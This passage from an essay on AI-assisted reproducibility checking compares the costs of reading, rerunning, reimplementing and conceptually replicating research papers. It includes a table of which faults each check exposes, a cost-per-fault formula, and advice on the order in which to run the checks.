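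Packages also save time and money. On the 45 CORE-Bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $8.43 per success with the original code and $4.34 with a package, and the median session fell from 33 minutes to 14. These figures don't include building the packages.

Using an agent still takes human effort. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) reports several case studies on a shared research network, which cost about $34 in API charges in total. The researchers estimated that the agent cut their effort to between a sixth and a quarter of what it would have been, counting the time they spent reviewing code, fixing errors and prompting it again. The saving is only a rough guess because they estimated the effort without the agent from memory.

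Computing is probably the largest cost of a rerun that includes training. If the checker only has to evaluate a finished model, repairs and review are likely to cost more than computing.

### Reimplementing

Writing the code again takes longer, and the time is hard to predict. In Hans and Bilionis's tests, GPT-5.4 took 1.2 to 13.0 hours per attempt, including experiments and waiting, on a laptop with access to a computing cluster. Times for the same paper typically differed by a factor of about two. For one paper, the agent recorded 71 executions in its first attempt and 12 in each of the others.

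Of the reimplementing agents Kohler and colleagues compared, the most accurate, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, also used the most tokens, took the longest and cost the most. The cost comparison leaves out the Codex systems, which ran on a subscription and didn't report charges. For the same paper, doubling the tokens an agent wrote was associated with a grade only 0.17 points higher, where one point is one letter grade, or 0.10 points higher after adjusting for differences between the systems. The agents chose how much to write, so the extra work may not have caused even these small differences.

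Older figures make reimplementation look cheaper than it is. In 2025, Kim and colleagues reported $0.15 to $0.90 and 7 to 24 minutes per attempt, but their agents kept most of the original code, and some of the experiments were shortened. Rebuilding whole papers was already expensive then. *PaperBench* (2025) relied on the original papers' authors to check its grading criteria. According to *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), PaperBench's full evaluation was so slow and costly that its developers added a version that grades the code without running it. That version costs less but doesn't compare results, which is the main reason to reimplement a method.

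Low success rates also raise the cost of each successful reproduction. In RECLAIM, the best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models, while the best agent on papers without code reproduced 15%. If attempts cost the same, a success without code would cost 2.7 times as much. The most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Testing each part along the way might save money overall.

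Settling a disagreement is often the most work in a reimplementation. The original code for the papers Kohler and colleagues examined averaged about 5,600 lines, and their human reviewers worked through whole papers so they could reuse what they learned about each one. Swapping components takes more computing. Explaining the 4.4-point gap in the email classifier took 20 training runs (four combinations with five seeds each), and testing the claim about the extra layer would take more.

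### Testing the claim anew

Nobody seems to have published the full cost of a conceptual replication by an agent. The nearest figures come from Gao and Xiao, whose agents tested defensible alternative analyses of existing data. Their assessments cost $28 to $96 per paper, with a median of $56, and took 2.0 to 4.9 hours of agent time. These figures don't cover collecting new data or designing a different experiment, and people would still have to judge whether the alternatives were sensible.

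A new test can also require several times as much computing. The film-review paper reports ten training runs, five seeds for each of two classifiers. Testing both on three new collections of reviews, with ten seeds each, would take 60 runs. Even so, the biggest demand is probably on experts' time, because someone has to find data that suit the claim and decide what would count against it. Agents in the ReplicatorBench test rarely found all the data they needed, so people probably still have to do much of that work.

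### Which check exposes which fault

Even a check that takes little effort is no use if it can't expose the fault. In the table below, "exposes" means a fault large enough to matter should show up when someone does the check well, though tracing it may take more work. "May" means whether the fault shows up depends on the details, and "cannot" means the outcome would look the same with or without the fault.

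| Fault | Reading | Rerun | Reimplementation | Conceptual replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported number comes from an old script or the wrong run | may | exposes | may | cannot |
| Supplied code doesn't run | may | exposes | cannot | cannot |
| Script prints typed-in results | exposes | cannot | exposes | may |
| Code contradicts the written method | exposes | cannot | exposes | may |
| Scripts contain hidden preprocessing | may | cannot | exposes | may |
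| Code leaks test data into training | exposes | cannot | may | may |
| Text leaves an important term undefined | may | cannot | may | may |
| Paper reports the luckiest of several runs | may | may, with new seeds | may | may |
| Supplied data contain duplicates | cannot | cannot | cannot | exposes |
| Paper describes an unfair comparison | may | cannot | cannot | exposes |
| Claim is broader than the evidence | cannot | cannot | cannot | exposes |

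The rerun has the most "cannot" entries, but it is the only check that reliably exposes a stale number. Shen and colleagues make a similar point about their auditing system, which both reads and runs code because neither step can replace the other.

Some entries depend on how much the checker examines. Reading the logs as well as the code makes it easier to spot a lucky run. Someone who explores the data file while reimplementing the method may notice the duplicates, even though the new scripts would produce the same misleading score.

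### The cost of each fault found

Suppose a check costs c per paper, a share p of papers have a particular fault, and the check detects a share r of those faults. Checking N papers costs N × c and finds N × p × r faults, so the cost per fault found is

c / (p × r)

In an example with invented numbers, the fault is a conflict between text and code that changes the main result, and 20% of papers have one. Reading costs $3 and detects half of these conflicts, while reimplementation costs $60 and detects 70%. The invented costs are roughly in line with the published figures.

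- Reading: 3 / (0.2 × 0.5) = $30 per fault found
- Reimplementation: 60 / (0.2 × 0.7) = $429 per fault found

Reading looks far cheaper, but the formula ignores false alarms. If a check raises a false alarms per paper and each costs s to dismiss, the cost per fault found becomes

(c + a × s) / (p × r)

A reading might produce six false alarms per paper. Most could be real conflicts that make no difference to the main result, but someone still has to work that out. A reimplementation might raise one false alarm for every two papers, because the new code contains a mistake, and each could take two hours to trace. With an expert at $60 an hour, the costs per fault found are:

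| Time to dismiss each false alarm from reading | Reading | Reimplementation |
|---|---|---|
| not counted, for either check | $30 | $429 |
| 10 minutes | $630 | $857 |
| 20 minutes | $1,230 | $857 |

The ranking changes at about 14 minutes. Confirming the real faults would add $10 to $20 to the reading figures and $120 to the reimplementation figures, but wouldn't change the order in the table. The share of papers with the fault doesn't affect this comparison, because both costs are divided by it.

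A checker can use the formula to decide what to improve. Halving the model's $3 charge would save almost nothing, while better filtering of harmless conflicts could save hundreds of dollars per fault found. The formula covers only one fault at a time, but a reimplementation may also expose hidden preprocessing that the reading missed. If a check can't detect a fault, r is zero and the check isn't worth running for that fault at any price.

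The value of the second check also depends on the result of the first. Under these assumed values, if a reader doesn't report the fault, the chance that the paper has it falls from 20% to about 11%. Reimplementation would then cost $771 per fault found instead of $429, ignoring false alarms and assuming the two checks miss faults independently. It would cost less if reimplementation is especially good at catching faults that readers miss, which seems likely for hidden preprocessing.

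### An order for one paper

Once someone has chosen a paper to check, a sensible default is to read the code, rerun it, reimplement the central claim, and then run a new test of that claim.

Reading the code comes first because it is cheap and can save the cost of the other checks. If a script prints hard-coded results, paying for GPUs to run it is pointless. Reading also helps the checker find the right command and settings for the rerun.

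The rerun should come before the reimplementation because it shows which number the supplied code produces. The 88.4 in the film-review table came from an earlier script, and a reimplementer who didn't know that could spend days looking for a mistake in correct new code. Running the original code with several seeds also shows how much the score varies, which the checker needs to judge whether the new code's score agrees.

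The reimplementation can usually cover only the central claim. Salunkhe and colleagues chose the cheapest experiment in each paper that still supported its main claim, rather than the largest model or the full set of tests. For the film-review paper, this means comparing short-first with random order and leaving any secondary tables for later.

A new test comes last because its failures have the most possible explanations. If short-first training doesn't help with product reviews, a checker who has done the earlier steps has fewer explanations to investigate, because they already know whether the original code followed the text and whether new code reproduces the film-review result. A failure at an earlier step needn't end the process, since the claim may still hold once someone has corrected a stale number.

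### When to use a different order

The main objection to this order is that reading the code spoils a later reimplementation by the same checker. Someone who has seen the 400-word filter may copy it or deliberately leave it out. Either way, the new program no longer shows what a reader would build from the text alone. Even a hint such as "check the length of the reviews" could reveal the filter.

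An agent can mostly avoid being influenced by the code if it reimplements the method in a fresh session without access to the code or the reader's notes, unless the code was in the model's training data. Human checkers would need a second expert, which could cost more than everything else. A person working alone who cares most about whether the description is complete should therefore reimplement the method first and read the code afterwards.

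When a paper's code isn't available, reimplementation is the only place to start. Of the 687 NeurIPS papers whose materials Salunkhe and colleagues verified with a classifier, 13% had public data but no code. Starting with reimplementation can also make sense when the method is short and many people will rebuild it from the text, or when the original code needs an enormous training run but a small experiment can test the claim.

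Other claims deserve a new test right away, such as those that rest on a comparison the paper shows to be unfair. The same is true when new data is very easy to produce, as with the arithmetic problems that Wu and colleagues generated to test random rewards. In such cases, it makes sense to follow Drummond's preference for changing the experiment over repeating it.

When a decision is urgent, the checker can run the first three checks at the same time in separate sessions. This may waste some computing if the reading turns up a fatal fault, but the expert can look at all the results together. If one agent's reading turns up a filter and another agent's reimplementation misses the published score, the filter is a likely explanation that the expert can test immediately, and neither agent has seen the other's work.
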